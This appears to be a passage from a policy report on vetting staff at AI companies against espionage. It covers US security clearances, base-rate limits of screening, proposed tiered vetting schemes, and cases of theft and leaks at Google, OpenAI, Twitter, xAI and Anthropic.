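Deemed export rules sort employees by citizenship, so they do not affect an American engineer who is deep in debt or secretly meeting a foreign intelligence officer. Governments use security clearances to look for these risks. Clearances involve the most thorough checks the US government routinely makes on people, yet some of the most damaging spies in American history held one. AI companies mostly run ordinary commercial checks and have to decide how much of the clearance process to copy.

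### How a clearance works

People can't apply for a clearance on their own. A federal agency or a cleared contractor must first sponsor them for a job that needs one, as Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues explain in *The Personnel Vetting Process*. A clearance is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on whether disclosing the information it covers could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security.

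The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Lying on it is a crime. The agency compares the answers with credit, identity and law-enforcement databases. An investigator then checks records and may interview the applicant, references and other contacts. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts more than 95 percent of these investigations.

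An adjudicator reads the file and applies 13 guidelines from a government-wide directive. Three concern loyalty: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence (such as relatives abroad whom a government could threaten) and foreign preference (putting another country's interests first). Seven concern reliability and exposure to blackmail: finances, personal conduct, crime, drugs, alcohol, psychological conditions and sexual behaviour. The last three cover past handling of protected information, misuse of computer systems, and outside activities such as working for a foreign organisation.

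Adjudicators weigh the whole person, so an old bankruptcy or a brother in Shanghai is not automatically disqualifying, but they must resolve any remaining doubt against the applicant. Some agencies also require a polygraph. Rejected applicants may be able to appeal.

The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five to ten years. It now runs continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check holders against records, including those on foreign travel, crime, credit, suspicious financial activity and suspected terrorism. Holders also update their questionnaire every five years, and must report certain changes in their lives and worrying behaviour by colleagues.

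To read classified information, a person needs both a clearance at that level and a validated "need to know" for the particular information. Agencies keep the most sensitive intelligence in compartments, each requiring separate permission. These limits depend on someone enforcing them. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard technician who posted classified documents to an online chat group, kept his access after supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence he did not need for his job.

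### Time and cost

An initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee took 243 days on average in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, according to the recruitment site ClearanceJobs. Starting the case took 20 days, investigating it 97 and adjudicating it 126. A Secret clearance took 197 days.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), the government's own scorecard, gives a lower figure of 60 days for investigations of high-risk posts, the group that includes Top Secret. Most of the difference is probably because the council counts only the fastest 90 percent of cases. The slowest cases matter a great deal to AI companies, because they employ many people who have lived abroad or have many foreign relatives, and these applicants give investigators more to check.

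Clearance delays are a long-standing problem. GAO found that agencies had missed their targets in nearly every phase, and that average times for initial Top Secret clearances lengthened between fiscal 2022 and 2025. DCSA's caseload has also grown, from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter, partly because of continuous vetting. The number of alerts waiting for an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000 within the quarter. Contractors complain that an unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new project, and that there is no deadline for resolving it.

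Agencies shorten the wait by letting people start work after a preliminary decision based on the form, fingerprints and quick database checks. The council estimates that about 80 percent of workers start this way, although only about half of agencies supplied data. This would also let a foreign agent with a clean record start work before an investigator has interviewed anyone.

The investigation is fairly cheap. DCSA has charged agencies around $5,000 for a Top Secret case and a few hundred dollars for a Secret one, and the government pays for investigations of contractors' staff. The main burden on an employer is having an engineer who must wait eight months to do the job.

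### The citizenship requirement

Non-citizens, including permanent residents, cannot hold a clearance. The most they can receive is a limited access authorisation, which the government grants rarely, to people with unusual expertise that a particular contract urgently needs. It goes no higher than Secret and covers only information that the government could release to the person's own country. Investigators must also be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life. These conditions would exclude most Chinese researchers, since the United States is unlikely to release secrets to China and could not easily investigate there.

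Clearances are therefore stricter about citizenship than the export rules. The Chinese-born permanent resident from the earlier example can see gate-all-around transistor technology without a licence. But if the government classified a model's weights, the company would have to keep them from both that engineer and the French citizen.

After naturalisation, the Chinese-born engineer could apply for a clearance like any other American, but investigators would probably look closely at parents or business interests in China. Such ties don't matter under the export rules once the engineer has a green card.

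### Spies who held clearances

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, vetted its staff and split the work into compartments, but the Soviet Union still obtained the design of the plutonium bomb from at least two physicists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory.

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had become a British subject, joined the American bomb project with a team of British scientists, and the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that it had vetted him. The British security service had a prewar report that he was a communist but let him work on the bomb, partly because his skills were scarce. He gave a Soviet courier a detailed account of the design in 1945 and confessed in 1950, after American codebreakers had read Soviet cables that pointed to him.

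Theodore Hall, who was born in New York, joined Los Alamos from Harvard at 18 with hardly any past to investigate. He approached the Soviets himself in 1944 because he thought an American monopoly on the bomb would be dangerous. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him.

Better vetting could have stopped Fuchs, since the warning was already on file, but it is hard to see what would have stopped Hall. Compartments might have limited what both men learned, but the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, believed that open discussion would speed up the work, so he held colloquia where scientists discussed the whole problem. AI companies face a similar choice over how widely to share training methods internally, since researchers also improve these by talking to one another.

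Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold the names of the agency's Soviet sources from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, and the Soviet Union executed at least ten of them. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. His spending should have been easier to detect than his lies, since he paid $540,000 in cash for a house while on a government salary. The financial guideline for clearances now lists "unexplained affluence" as a warning sign, and continuous vetting is much better suited to finding it than a check every five years.

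Continuous vetting would have been less useful against Edward Snowden, the National Security Agency contractor who gave journalists many secret files in 2013. The House intelligence committee later said he had taken about 1.5 million documents. The government has not shown that a foreign service recruited or paid him, so there may have been no debt, deposit or handler for a database to find. He could take so much because his work on the agency's computers gave him wide access. Tighter limits on copying files would probably have been more effective than another interview.

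These men may not be typical. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), by Katherine Herbig of the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, covers 173 known American spies and compares those who began before and after 1990. Two-thirds of the later group had volunteered, and 80 percent received no payment. They were more likely than earlier spies to be naturalised citizens with foreign ties, which supports investigators' focus on those ties. But 37 percent of the later group had no clearance.

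Herbig's figures include only spies whom the authorities identified, and people who spy for money or ignore basic precautions may be easier to catch. The figures also omit any foreign agents whom the questionnaire deterred from applying.

### Foreign visitors to the nuclear laboratories

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, also do a lot of unclassified science with foreign researchers. AI companies are in a similar position, with a few very sensitive assets and many foreign staff who do not need access to them. The Energy Department, which owns the laboratories, approves foreign visitors individually. Officials review the subject of each visit, assign a host who is responsible for the visitor, and check people from "sensitive" countries against intelligence and law-enforcement files.

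The weapons laboratories did not always run background checks on foreign visitors. In a 1997 audit, GAO found that visitors from sensitive countries had risen from about 500 a year in the late 1980s to about 1,800 in the mid-1990s. Los Alamos and Sandia obtained background checks on only about 5 percent of their visitors from these countries, because the Energy Department had excused the two laboratories from most of the requirement. Some visitors with suspected links to foreign intelligence got in without officials knowing about those links. GAO had reported similar weaknesses in 1988.

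In 1999, after allegations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos, Congress required a background review before the nuclear weapons laboratories admitted anyone from a sensitive country. In December 2024, it barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the laboratories' non-public areas unless the Department of Energy grants a waiver.

GAO's audits measured whether the checks took place, and did not establish that unchecked visitors stole anything. They suggest that a vetting rule will weaken if the people who run it find it a nuisance. The exemption had an understandable motive, since the checks were slow and the laboratories wanted the scientists. AI companies would face the same pressure, and probably more of it, because they compete with one another for staff.

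### Three spies among 3,000 employees

Even careful vetting has trouble finding spies when they are very rare. Suppose three of an AI company's 3,000 employees are spies, and its screening flags 80 percent of spies and 5 percent of everyone else.

The screen will on average flag 2.4 of the three spies and about 150 of the 2,997 loyal employees, or 152 people in all. Only about 2 of those 152 are spies. In general, the share of flagged people who are spies is:

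(spies × detection rate) ÷ (spies × detection rate + loyal staff × false-alarm rate)

On average, 2.4 of the 152 people flagged would be spies, or 1.6 percent. If the company dismissed everyone the screen flagged, it would lose about 60 loyal employees for each spy it removed, and it would still have a roughly even chance of missing at least one of the three spies. For half of the flagged people to be spies, the screen could wrongly flag only two or three of the 2,997 loyal staff.

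The fullest treatment of this problem is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a study of the test the Energy Department was using on laboratory staff. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Lowering the threshold for suspicion catches more spies but also accuses more innocent people.

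| Case | People flagged | Spies flagged | Loyal staff flagged | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company with 3,000 staff and 3 spies | 152 | 2.4 | 150 | 0.6 |
| Council's example, suspicious threshold | 1,606 | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Council's example, lenient threshold | 41 | 2 | 39 | 8 |

At the suspicious threshold, the council's test wrongly flags 16 percent of loyal staff, three times the rate in the AI company example. Yet the council thought polygraph screening could not reach an accuracy index of 0.90 in practice. All 57 studies it used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, where the examinee knows what the question is about. Screening questions, such as whether someone has ever disclosed secrets, are vaguer. A foreign intelligence service can also train its agents to alter their physiological responses.

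The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees, and it applied the same arithmetic to any method of similar accuracy. Nobody has shown that checks of bank records or foreign contacts are accurate enough to avoid this problem.

How well a polygraph identifies spies depends more on how rare spies are than on how accurate the test is. The National Research Council compared two settings for the same test, with an accuracy index of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of the guilty. Among criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, 81 percent of those who fail the test are lying. When one person in 1,000 is guilty, only 0.4 percent of those who fail are lying.

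One spy per 1,000 employees may even be too high an estimate for an ordinary workplace. The council counted one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history, though others may have escaped notice. AI companies may attract spies at a higher rate, because they have valuable secrets and weaker checks, but nobody has published a reliable figure. If their rate matched the FBI's, a company of 3,000 would most likely have no spies but would still flag 150 people.

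A screen is more useful as the first step of an inquiry. If the company could give the 152 people a second, unrelated check with the same error rates, about nine would be flagged again, two of them spies, and investigators could look closely at all nine. But the two checks would have to make different mistakes, and a well-prepared agent with a clean invented history might pass both. The council found no serious research on combining screening methods this way, and noted that the polygraph has no more accurate follow-up test.

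The council thought polygraph screening could still discourage spies from applying and prompt some employees to admit violations, even if it rarely caught anyone. These benefits depend on people believing the test works, but the council warned that the same belief can endanger security by making managers careless about other precautions.

The practical alternative to screening all staff is to investigate suspicious events. An engineer who copies 400 gigabytes to an unfamiliar machine at night is far more likely to be guilty than an employee chosen at random. Background information is then much more useful, because investigators can use it to judge a suspect instead of sorting through thousands of people who have done nothing wrong.

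### Grading checks by what a role can reach

Just Security proposes a three-level system in which AI companies match the depth of vetting to the harm an employee could do, as the federal government already does with its own jobs.

| Role at an AI company | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Most staff | Immigration status and government lists of restricted people |
| Staff who use unreleased models or test them for help with weapons or hacking | A review of substantive foreign contacts |
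| The few who can move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, factors taken from the clearance guidelines, and continuous vetting |

The middle check, for substantive contacts, comes from the State Department's arms export rules. They define such contacts to include regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there. Applied mechanically, this definition would flag almost every Chinese-born researcher who calls their parents. The company would have recreated a nationality rule and might face a discrimination claim. The reviewer therefore has to distinguish a weekly call home from undisclosed consulting for a Chinese laboratory.

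A task force of security specialists from AI companies, government and data centre operators has drafted a more demanding scheme, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It describes how a developer could defend itself against the most capable states, the level of security RAND calls SL5. It sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access up to the custodians of the weights.

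Staff at every level would complete a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government form but checked only against sources that a private company can lawfully use. The company would rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level, staff would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth level, they would also give notice of travel, and the company would interview them and their referees. Custodians would also accept restrictions after they leave.

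In case the checks miss someone, the scheme would require two people to authorise critical operations on protected models and two people to be present in the most secure areas. This is a sensible response to the base-rate problem, because a lone spy would still need a colleague's help to take the weights.

The two proposals differ most in how they treat ordinary staff. *Just Security* would check a typical employee against lists, while the task force would collect years of personal history from everyone. The second approach gathers more information about people who know training methods but cannot access the weights. It would also produce many more false alarms, and the company would hold records of its employees' debts and foreign relatives, which a foreign intelligence service would want to steal.

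If the company in the earlier example gave its closest vetting only to the 100 people who could move weights, the same screen would wrongly flag five people instead of 150, and the company could investigate all five properly. That group would usually contain no spies if they were spread evenly across the staff, but a foreign intelligence service would probably target it, which makes scrutiny there more worthwhile.

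This approach works much less well for training methods, because so many people need to know them. A company that wanted to vet everyone who knew something valuable about training would have to vet most of its research staff.

### The arguments over closer vetting

According to *AI Security Priorities*, standard commercial checks typically cover criminal records and previous employment. They would not find the debts, foreign intelligence contacts or family pressures that can make a loyal employee vulnerable to recruitment. If closer vetting revealed an engineer's gambling debts, the company could help the engineer or move them to work without access to the weights before a foreign intelligence service made an offer.

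Vetting also judges people individually. A citizenship rule would have excluded Fuchs but not Hall, Ames or Snowden, and would exclude thousands of harmless foreign researchers too. Formal clearances also help companies, because officials could give cleared staff classified warnings about the foreign intelligence services targeting them.

*AI Security Priorities* accepts that overly strict personnel rules can slow research and make a company less attractive to talented people. They can also create single points of failure by leaving only a few people able to do essential work. People who object to telling an employer about medical treatment or a relative's politics can usually find another job in the industry, and they may be no riskier than those who agree to it.

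Historically, background checks have been good at finding what is already on file or visible in a bank account, as with Fuchs's politics and Ames's house, but poor at predicting whether someone will change their mind after being hired. An AI company would probably benefit most from closely vetting the people who can move weights, provided it also limits what any one of them can do alone. Deep checks on the whole staff would cost far more and mostly flag innocent people.

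### Who would run the checks

Private companies have to vet staff without access to the government's files. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough against the most capable states, and they list government involvement as an open question. Existing clearances would be hard to use because most work on commercial models is unclassified.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" shared intelligence, joint tests of the companies' defences and help with vetting personnel.

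The memorandum does not specify what help officials would give. They might check a company's job applicants against intelligence files, or only advise the company on how to run a better check. The memorandum does not set standards for staff, mention foreign employees or require any company to take part. The 120 days ended on October 3, but officials do not have to publish what they agreed under the memorandum.

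In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, argues that the government should design the screening itself, with exceptions to employment law if necessary. He would give the task to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, working with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. He cites nuclear power as a precedent. Federal rules require plant operators to check the identity, work history, credit and criminal record of anyone who will enter protected areas unescorted, and to arrange a psychological assessment. Because these rules do not require US citizenship, they are a better model than clearances for AI companies with many foreign staff.

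In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (November 30, 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argued that Washington must treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. Mandatory vetting would fit that principle, whereas NSPM-11 leaves the decision about vetting to each company.

State law is a more immediate obstacle. Most frontier developers are based in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, obtain written permission, and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from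 checking for foreign influence. If a spy received the report, the spy's handlers would learn what investigators know.

*Just Security* suggests two ways around the problem. The government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access, or Congress could override the state's procedures for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs. Either would protect investigators' sources. But the base-rate calculation is also the best argument for the California law. If about 150 of the 152 people a screen flags are loyal, most of those reports will describe someone who has done nothing wrong, and that person is often best placed to spot a confused identity or someone else's debt.

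A bare recommendation from an intelligence agency would remove that safeguard. An AI engineer could then be worse off than an applicant for a government clearance, who may be able to appeal. Congress could reduce the problem by pairing any exception with an independent reviewer who can see the secret file and hear the employee's side.

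## Would these rules have stopped the known thefts and leaks at AI companies?

Enough is public about six thefts and leaks at AI and internet companies to test the rules against them. Two led to jury convictions. Public accounts of the other four come from a criminal charge, a lawsuit and two press reports, so parts of them may be wrong.

### A Google engineer with a company in China

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019 to help develop its supercomputing data centres, according to Courthouse News. Particle.news' *Jury Convicts Ex-Google Engineer of Economic Espionage for Stealing AI Secrets* reports that prosecutors said he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI documents to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described the hardware and software that Google uses to train and run large models. According to the 2024 indictment,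 Ding avoided attention by pasting text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those.

Ding had meanwhile started an AI company in China. Mountain View Voice reported that he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He moved the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. Google found the old uploads only after learning that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the company's chief executive. According to the indictment, a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while he was in China, so that he seemed to be at work.

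In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. The evidence included his application to a Chinese talent programme, in which, according to the Department of Justice, he promised to help China reach computing capabilities "on par with the international level". Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found no proof of deliberate collusion with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

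The theft convictions stood, and each carried a maximum of ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026).

The deemed export rule would have applied to Ding only if he had no green card and the documents contained listed technology, such as advanced chip designs. Even then, Google might not have needed a licence, because BIS exempted foreign staff in the United States when it tightened the chip rules in October 2022. Ownership rules were irrelevant because Ding got the information as an employee.

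Vetting Ding in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because he started his company later. Regular rechecks and a duty to report outside business might have worked better. Ding would presumably have lied about his business, as he hid his trip to Beijing, but his appearance there was public. An investigator could have found it a few weeks before Google did, although Ding had already uploaded more than 2,000 pages by then.

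### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, an OpenAI team that searches offices for listening devices found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Executives often discussed unpublished research and government business there. On October 9, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), someone had installed the device about two days before the search, and Alfozan had no authority to attend meetings in that room.

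Prosecutors have since alleged that investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings, along with AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026). They also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data (Forlini, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, 2026).

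The alleged link to Saudi Arabia comes mainly from the bail arguments. In October prosecutors told the court that Alfozan had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and was preparing to leave the country. They alleged that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). A member of the royal family was allegedly recruiting him for an AI project and wrote that "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), summarising a *Wired* report.

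None of this is part of the charge against Alfozan, who is accused only of intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that the complaint does not allege spying. However, Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026) reports that prosecutors said in October they might bring further charges.

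Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first ordered Alfozan held, partly because the Saudi consulate had offered to pay whatever bail he set. On November 24 Tse released him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors said their investigation was not finished, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). The next day they asked the court to revoke his release. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that a judge would hear the request on December 3.

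If the allegations are true, the deemed export rule still would not have helped, because OpenAI had not invited Alfozan into these meetings. A ban on foreign staff would have excluded him unless he had a green card, but the FBI did not specify his immigration status.

An ordinary background check would have found the engineer's degrees from MIT and Berkeley and his five years at Meta. A clearance-style questionnaire would also have covered foreign contacts, and the messages that prosecutors describe ran throughout 2025 and 2026. Disclosing those contacts would have led to more questions, and OpenAI would have had grounds to dismiss him if he lied about them. Yet a Saudi engineer whose government wants him home for an AI project could easily have such contacts without being a spy.

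### Saudi recruitment at Twitter

Saudi officials persuaded two Twitter employees to use their work logins to obtain private data about users between November 2014 and May 2015, according to a criminal complaint summarised by the Department of Justice. The users included dissidents and critics of the Saudi government. One of the employees, Ahmad Abouammo, was an American citizen. A jury convicted him in 2022 on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Straight Arrow News' *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia* reports that he took bribes for the information.

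The other employee, Ali Alzabarah, was a Saudi citizen. He flew to Saudi Arabia in December 2015, shortly after Twitter confronted him. Prosecutors indicted him with Abouammo in November 2019, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, but because he had left the country, the charges against him remain allegations. Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter about him, according to a 2018 report in *The New York Times*. A company checking its own staff would not have had that information. This is an argument for the government help with vetting that NSPM-11 offers AI developers.

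The case is evidence both for and against judging employees by nationality. A ban on Saudi citizens would not have kept out Abouammo, a US citizen whose bank records would have been a better clue than his citizenship. But it would have kept out Alzabarah, whom prosecutors accused of looking up more than 6,000 accounts, far more than Abouammo, so it would have prevented most of the alleged damage. It would also have excluded every other Saudi engineer, and the Saudi officials might have recruited more Americans instead.

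A company controlled by the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal was one of Twitter's larger shareholders in those years, but the charges concern payments to employees and do not depend on the shareholding.

### Engineers who leave for a competitor

xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. According to its complaint, Li sold about $7 million of xAI shares, accepted a job at OpenAI and copied confidential files about the Grok models to a personal account shortly before resigning. He then allegedly deleted logs to hide what he had done. The company said it found the copying about two weeks later, in a routine review of its security logs, and that Li, at a meeting with his lawyers present, admitted taking files. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Because the suit is civil, xAI has to prove less than a prosecutor would.

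xAI also sued OpenAI itself, accusing it of hiring xAI engineers to obtain secrets. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the first version of that suit but let xAI amend it. OpenAI faces a similar claim from Apple, which has sued it together with former Apple employees. OpenAI replied that Apple had failed to show they stole any confidential information, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Says Apple Has Only Itself to Blame in Trade-Secret Fight*.

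These disputes are between American companies. An employee who needed a deemed export licence at xAI could take the same knowledge to OpenAI if OpenAI also obtained a licence. Vetting would not help much more, because a job offer from a rival in the same city is not a sign of debt or foreign influence, and most engineers who receive one steal nothing. xAI's logs revealed the alleged copying, but only after the files had gone.

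Logs would be less useful against someone who photographs a screen. In February 2026 a federal grand jury charged several Silicon Valley engineers with stealing trade secrets. One defendant, Samaneh Ghandali, allegedly photographed about 24 screens on the work computer of a co-defendant, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, the night before the couple travelled to Iran. The screens allegedly showed secrets of the chip designer Qualcomm, according to Fintool, which also reports that Khosravi had served in the Iranian military before immigrating. A clearance investigator would have asked him about that service. The defendants also allegedly took deliberate steps to avoid detection, according to an FBI official quoted by the Department of Justice.

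### Two intrusions from outside

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April but did not inform the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. *The New York Times* made the incident public in July 2024.

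Rules about employees and investors could not have stopped the hacker, who was neither. The theft is still relevant to those rules because researchers explain training methods to one another in staff chat. A developer could license every foreign employee correctly and still leave those discussions open to anyone who steals one login. Splitting the discussions into smaller groups would have reduced what the hacker could read.

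In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that members of a private online group had been using Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking-capable model Anthropic had limited to selected organisations. One member had access to Anthropic's systems through work for a contractor. The group reportedly guessed the model's online address from the pattern Anthropic used for its other models. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment.

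The group reportedly used the model without copying it, so this was a failure to control access, not a theft of weights. Checking the nationality of Anthropic's own staff would have made no difference. A background check on the contractor's worker might well have found nothing, since curiosity about a new model is not a sign of disloyalty. It would have been more effective to check that each account was authorised to use that model, whatever address the user typed.

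### The cases and the rules

The table gives a judgement of whether each safeguard would probably have prevented the loss, based on accounts from courts, companies or journalists.

| Case | Standing | Deemed export controls | Ownership rules | Clearance-style vetting | Technical monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Convicted of theft, espionage counts overturned, appealing | Probably not | No | Possibly, through rechecks of outside business | Missed the uploads until Google had another reason to look |
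| Alfozan, OpenAI | Charged with interception | No | No | Possibly, through questions about foreign contacts | A search found the device after about two days |
| Abouammo and Alzabarah, Twitter | Abouammo convicted, Alzabarah charged | No | No | Possibly, through payments or foreign contacts | Limits on looking up accounts could have helped |
| Li, xAI | Civil suit | No | No | Unlikely | Logs revealed the copying afterwards |
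| Intrusion at OpenAI, 2023 | Press report | No | No | No | Could have limited what the hacker read |
| Mythos Preview, Anthropic | Press report, company investigation | No | No | Unlikely | Checks on each account could have blocked it |

Ownership rules would not have prevented any of the six cases. That is weak evidence against them, because an investor who learns something in a board meeting breaks no law and steals no files, so the loss would not appear in a list of thefts.

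The cases are a better test of deemed export controls, because they include foreign engineers, the kind of employee those controls cover. Even for them, the controls would have made little difference, mostly because the information was not on the control list or because the accused took things their employer had never agreed to show them. A complete bar on foreign staff would have prevented more, including some or all of what Ding, Alzabarah and Alfozan are said to have done, but no American rule in force goes that far.

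Vetting might have helped in three cases. Ding started his side business after he was hired, and Saudi officials recruited the Twitter staff when they already worked there, so a check at hiring would have missed both. Alfozan's alleged Saudi contacts began before OpenAI hired him, so asking about such contacts at hiring might have revealed them. The "possibly" entries are generous to vetting, because warning signs are easier to recognise once the culprit is known. Across a whole workforce, the same signs would mostly point to innocent people.

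Technical measures were relevant in every case but did not always work. Google's monitoring did not catch Ding's uploads at the time, while OpenAI's search caught the recorder quickly. Such measures at least do not require anyone to guess who the thief will be.

### What the list leaves out

Most of these losses became public long after they happened. The press did not report the 2023 intrusion until more than a year later, and prosecutors did not charge the Twitter employees until four years after the spying. Thefts at AI companies in 2026 may therefore become public in 2028 or later, if at all. A company also has little reason to announce a leak that no law requires it to disclose.

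The people who get caught are probably less careful than those who don't. Ding spoke at a public conference about the company he was building on stolen documents, and the person accused of bugging OpenAI allegedly left a second recorder in an unattended bag with his wallet and identification.

The known cases could be misleading if trained agents are caught less often than careless thieves. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but suppose that investigators catch half of all careless thieves and only one in twenty trained agents. If they had caught five careless thieves and one agent, the best guess would be ten careless thieves and twenty agents in total. Intelligence services would then be responsible for most of the thefts, even though most of the known cases involved greedy employees.

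The cases also don't show that foreign employees steal more often than Americans. At least three of the five named employees in the table are foreign nationals. But if half of the staff at such companies were foreign and everyone were equally likely to steal, a group of five thieves would include three or more foreigners half the time. Investigators may also look harder at foreign suspects, which would raise the number of foreigners caught.

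The list is also biased against the rules, because it leaves out any theft that a rule prevented. The cases do show how losses happen, but they are poor evidence of how many losses each rule prevents.

No confirmed theft or leak has included model weights. Thieves took documents, discussions and user data, which ordinary employees can read. But a state that had copied a model's weights would have good reason to hide it, so such a theft might not be publicly known.

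### What developers have changed

OpenAI had tightened its security well before the arrest. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, moved some of its technology to computers with no internet connection and limited who could know about sensitive projects. While it was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss the work in shared offices only with colleagues on the project. Such limits apply equally to Americans and should reduce what any one employee learns, but they evidently did not keep a recorder out of the executive conference room.

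OpenAI's response to the discovery also had a gap. The company says it restricted Alfozan's access to its systems and parts of the office, suspended his network access and took back his equipment. It delayed dismissing him to avoid disrupting the FBI's investigation. According to the FBI, he still got back into the conference room on October 5 and looked behind the television. Cameras recorded the visit, and OpenAI says it used its own models to analyse the device and identify who had planted it.

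Developers have also recruited people who know how intelligence services work. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and the company has reportedly hired from the CIA. Former officers can recognise a recruitment attempt that an engineer might mistake for a consulting offer. They are probably most useful for persuading staff to report such approaches, which background checks cannot do.

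Applicants with false identities are a different problem. Anthropic warned investors that such people had applied for its jobs, but did not identify who was behind them. The best-documented fraud of this type is North Korean. In 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives had used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and do the work at large American technology companies. That July a court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. She had kept their company laptops running at her home so the workers appeared to be in the United States.

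These workers often used the stolen identities of real Americans. A deemed export check would have cleared them because their documents showed them to be citizens, and a criminal record search would have covered the person whose identity they had stolen. An employer has a better chance of catching the fraud by meeting applicants in person, comparing their faces with their documents and handing over the laptop at the office.

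## What have other countries' restrictions on engineers and owners achieved?

The chip industry is the closest test of these rules outside AI, because chipmaking know-how is also partly in files and partly in engineers' heads. *Safeguarding the Global Chip Supply* (Simov and Swanström, 2025) reports that Taiwan produces about 60 percent of the world's chips and 95 percent of the most advanced ones. Chinese companies have been hiring Taiwan's engineers for years. A director of one Taiwanese chip design firm says they often offered five times the local salary, and later ten times.

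### Taiwan's protected technologies

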